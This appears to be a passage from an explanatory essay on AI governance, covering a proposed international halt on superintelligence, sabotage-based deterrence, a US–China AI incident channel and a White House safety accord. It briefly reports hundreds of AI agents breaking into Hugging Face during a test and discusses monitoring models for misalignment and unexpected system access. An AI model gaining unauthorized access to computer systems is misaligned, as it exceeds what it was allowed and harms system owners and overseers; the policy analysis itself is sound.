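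The agreement also answers the questions Yudkowsky asked Critch about force. If a country or company seemed to be developing superintelligence, coalition members would begin with measures like sanctions and visa bans. In an emergency, or if everything else failed, they could use narrowly targeted cyberattacks or military strikes. They would have to explain their reasons publicly and stop once the dangerous work stopped, and the council would review their actions. This is close to Critch's idea that humanity should be able to shut down dangerous projects but AGI developers should not do it themselves.

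None of this requires a highly capable AI. Scher and colleagues believe that the agreement would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it now. If they are right, states could achieve a pivotal outcome in a world with no capable system, at least while the halt lasted. They would keep it in place until, for example, alignment researchers had succeeded consistently for years and experts agreed on how to align a superintelligence, which might take decades. If the halt had a 3% chance of collapsing each year, it would have only a 54% chance of lasting twenty years.

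Scher and colleagues admit that governments don't yet have the will to adopt such an agreement. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China also stopped but the two countries didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer might catch up in a couple of years. A member state could also run a secret project and, because the agreement would let countries keep their existing chips, might build a superintelligence before the others could respond. Dismantling the chips and the factories that make them could delay such a country by a decade or more, but would deprive people of the AI they already use safely.

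Powers to inspect chips and monitor researchers could also help an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues think the present race is more dangerous in this respect, since ten people or fewer might control an aligned superintelligence. That comparison depends on someone succeeding in aligning it, which they consider unlikely.

### Deterrence through sabotage

States might also restrain one another without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang proposed that states deter dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction.

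A state that seems about to build a superintelligence threatens its rivals, because it could either control the AI and dominate them or lose control of it and endanger everyone. The rivals therefore have good reason to disable the project first, and a state that expects this has less reason to begin. Sabotage might start with covert interference in a training run, escalate to cyberattacks on data centres and power stations, and end with bombing. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought that AI projects were already vulnerable enough to put states in roughly this situation. To make it more stable, they recommended that states clarify what would provoke an attack and build data centres far from cities. They also wanted governments to keep advanced chips and dangerous AI away from terrorists.

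Spies, hackers and missiles could do all this without a superintelligence. Whether the threat would work depends on how likely the rivals are to succeed. Let V be what a state would gain from building a superintelligence, C what it would lose if rivals disabled the project, and q the chance that they find and disable it in time. The state has no reason to go ahead if

qC > (1 − q)V

or equivalently if q is greater than V/(V + C). If the gain would be nine times the loss, q has to exceed 90%. Rivals with a 90% chance of detecting the project and a 90% chance of disabling it once they have would succeed only 81% of the time, so the state would go ahead. But a government that thinks a superintelligence might kill its own citizens expects to gain much less, and a smaller threat would deter it.

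The comparison with nuclear weapons is weakest on timing. In nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate for an obvious attack, whereas sabotage has to come before the disaster, when people may still disagree about whether a project is dangerous. From outside, a data centre training a superintelligence may look much like one training a better chatbot. A state therefore risks acting too late if it waits until it is certain, and starting a war over a project that wasn't dangerous if it strikes early.

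Successful sabotage might also achieve little. Destroying a data centre delays a project, but the researchers keep their knowledge and may have copies of the model elsewhere. The threat gives states a reason to make their projects harder to attack by scattering them or putting them underground. Scher and colleagues think that states probably don't have large secret AI facilities yet, but may build them as they come to understand what superintelligence would mean for their power. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* treats the likelihood and stability of a similar arrangement, which it calls "Threat of Sabotage", as open research questions.

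States can deter one another without coordinating. If each state watches its rivals and prepares to sabotage them for its own protection, the states are interacting indirectly. Each would prefer to be the only one able to sabotage the others, and none of them planned any restraint that results. Similarly, two shops may keep their prices low because each fears losing customers to the other.

States begin to coordinate when they agree on what would provoke an attack, admit each other's inspectors, or set up a way to explain a suspicious training run. In 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had nearly led to nuclear war, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline, although each still relied on threats to deter the other. Deterrence without coordination could hold back dangerous projects for a time, but agreements like these would make it less likely to end in accidental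 war.

### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China took a small step towards such an agreement in September 2026, when President Xi Jinping visited Washington. They announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the official statements, which are almost identical except that the White House uses "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI.

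The White House did not say when the US-China channel for AI incidents would open, which incidents would justify using it, or what information each side would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek news report. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy specialist Paul Triolo suggests one government might warn the other when an AI agent gains unauthorized access to computers in either country. Such a break-in has already happened within the United States. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Triolo says both governments would first have to make their companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones were serious enough to pass on.

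Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official whom VOA also quotes, thought the summit's limited results might be close to the most that US-China relations allow. The United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides also expected to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release, and that a meeting in Shenzhen later that month would advance the dialogue.

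MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its draft agreement describes how the two countries might reach a full halt in stages. In the first stage, they would promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure and begin tracking chips at home. In the second, they would set up secure channels between senior officials and warn each other before major training runs. In the third, they would negotiate limits on training and test ways to verify them. The incident channel would provide part of the second stage, but the September announcements don't include training limits, a chip-tracking system or inspections.

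A working channel for reporting incidents could still prevent a disaster. If an American AI agent accidentally attacked a Chinese hospital, a quick explanation might stop China from treating it as an act of war. But the channel wouldn't stop anyone from building the AI that causes such incidents, and a warning would be useless if the first serious incident killed everyone.

### The White House accord

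Separately, Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord in late September 2026 that provides for internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments legally binding.

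On 3 December, administration officials met the signatories, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and set deadlines (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). Each company agreed that by the end of 2026 it would form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It would also announce by then how it planned to monitor its models' alignment and keep them from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for these controls would be in place by 31 January 2027, when each company also aimed to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

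The accord works somewhat like the imagined checkers that each protected a single developer. It could make each signatory safer without any of them stopping a rival. But the companies may set low standards, and an auditor can't reliably find a misaligned AI if nobody knows how to recognize one. A company could also legally abandon the controls if it decided they were slowing it down.

Even if the controls worked very well, they would cover only the companies that signed. Suppose ten leading developers each have a 2% chance of causing a fatal disaster, and the accord reduces that chance to 0.2% for the six that signed. The chance that at least one developer causes a disaster falls from 18% to 9%. Nearly all the remaining danger comes from the four that didn't sign, and neither the accord nor the dialogue with China gives anyone the authority to stop them.
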